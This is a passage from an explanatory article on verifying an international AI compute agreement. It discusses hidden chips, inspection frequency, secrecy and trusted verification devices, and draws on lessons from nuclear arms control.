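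Software progress is even harder to inspect. In the chip example, the hidden 50,000 chips needed 19 months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. If researchers made training three times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about six months. Annual inspectors would have at least one chance to find the chips during a 19-month run, but might arrive after a six-month run had finished. An agreement would need either more frequent inspections or a cap that falls as methods improve, and states would have to agree on the rate of improvement even though developers keep their best methods secret.

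### Secrets and distrust

The records that would prove compliance would also be useful to competitors and attackers. A full training record would show a competitor how to build the model, and detailed plans of a data centre would help a thief or saboteur. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would threaten to attack each other's AI infrastructure to deter any of them from seeking dominance in AI. A state that expected such attacks would be reluctant to give its rivals a list of its data centres.

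Locations are the easier part of this problem, because large data centres already show up in satellite images. For the more sensitive details, inspectors could work inside the building, take no data away and report only whether the run stayed within the limit. They could also run their checks on a computer that both countries had examined and that could output only "pass" or "fail". Researchers have studied similar devices for confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. Each side would still worry that the other had tampered with the device, so they might build several and let the inspectors choose one at random.

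Cooperation on safety technology raises similar worries. Hatz cites Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that more complex technologies required closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A short incident notice is therefore a more realistic first step for Washington and Beijing than joint work on the internal controls of their best models.

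Secrecy rules wouldn't help if a government lied. The test-ban network deals with this by giving all member states the raw data, so any country that distrusts the official analysis can do its own. An AI agreement could give each side the same power readings, chip lists and satellite images. A government that cheated would then have to falsify several kinds of evidence consistently, which is harder than falsifying one. Inspectors could also choose sites at short notice, and governments would surely keep using their own intelligence services to check.

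These measures don't need to catch every violation, as long as they catch important ones early enough. Suppose inspectors visit every six months and have a 50% chance of finding the 50,000 hidden chips each time. They would make three visits before the chips reached 10²⁷ FLOP, so their chance of finding them by then would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. That might deter a government with a lot to lose from being caught. It would be less reassuring if a single undetected model could do enormous harm.

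A rival also has to believe the agreement is fair. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it. In a study included in Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They also argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each thought limiting the spread was in its own interest.

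Chip records would revive this dispute. China would have little reason to report its chips accurately if the United States could use the list to trace smugglers and tighten export controls. The agreement could forbid that use, but the U.S. government would then have to ignore evidence that companies were breaking U.S. law. The two governments could start talking in September 2026 partly because they left export controls out, and they couldn't leave them out of an agreement based on counting chips.
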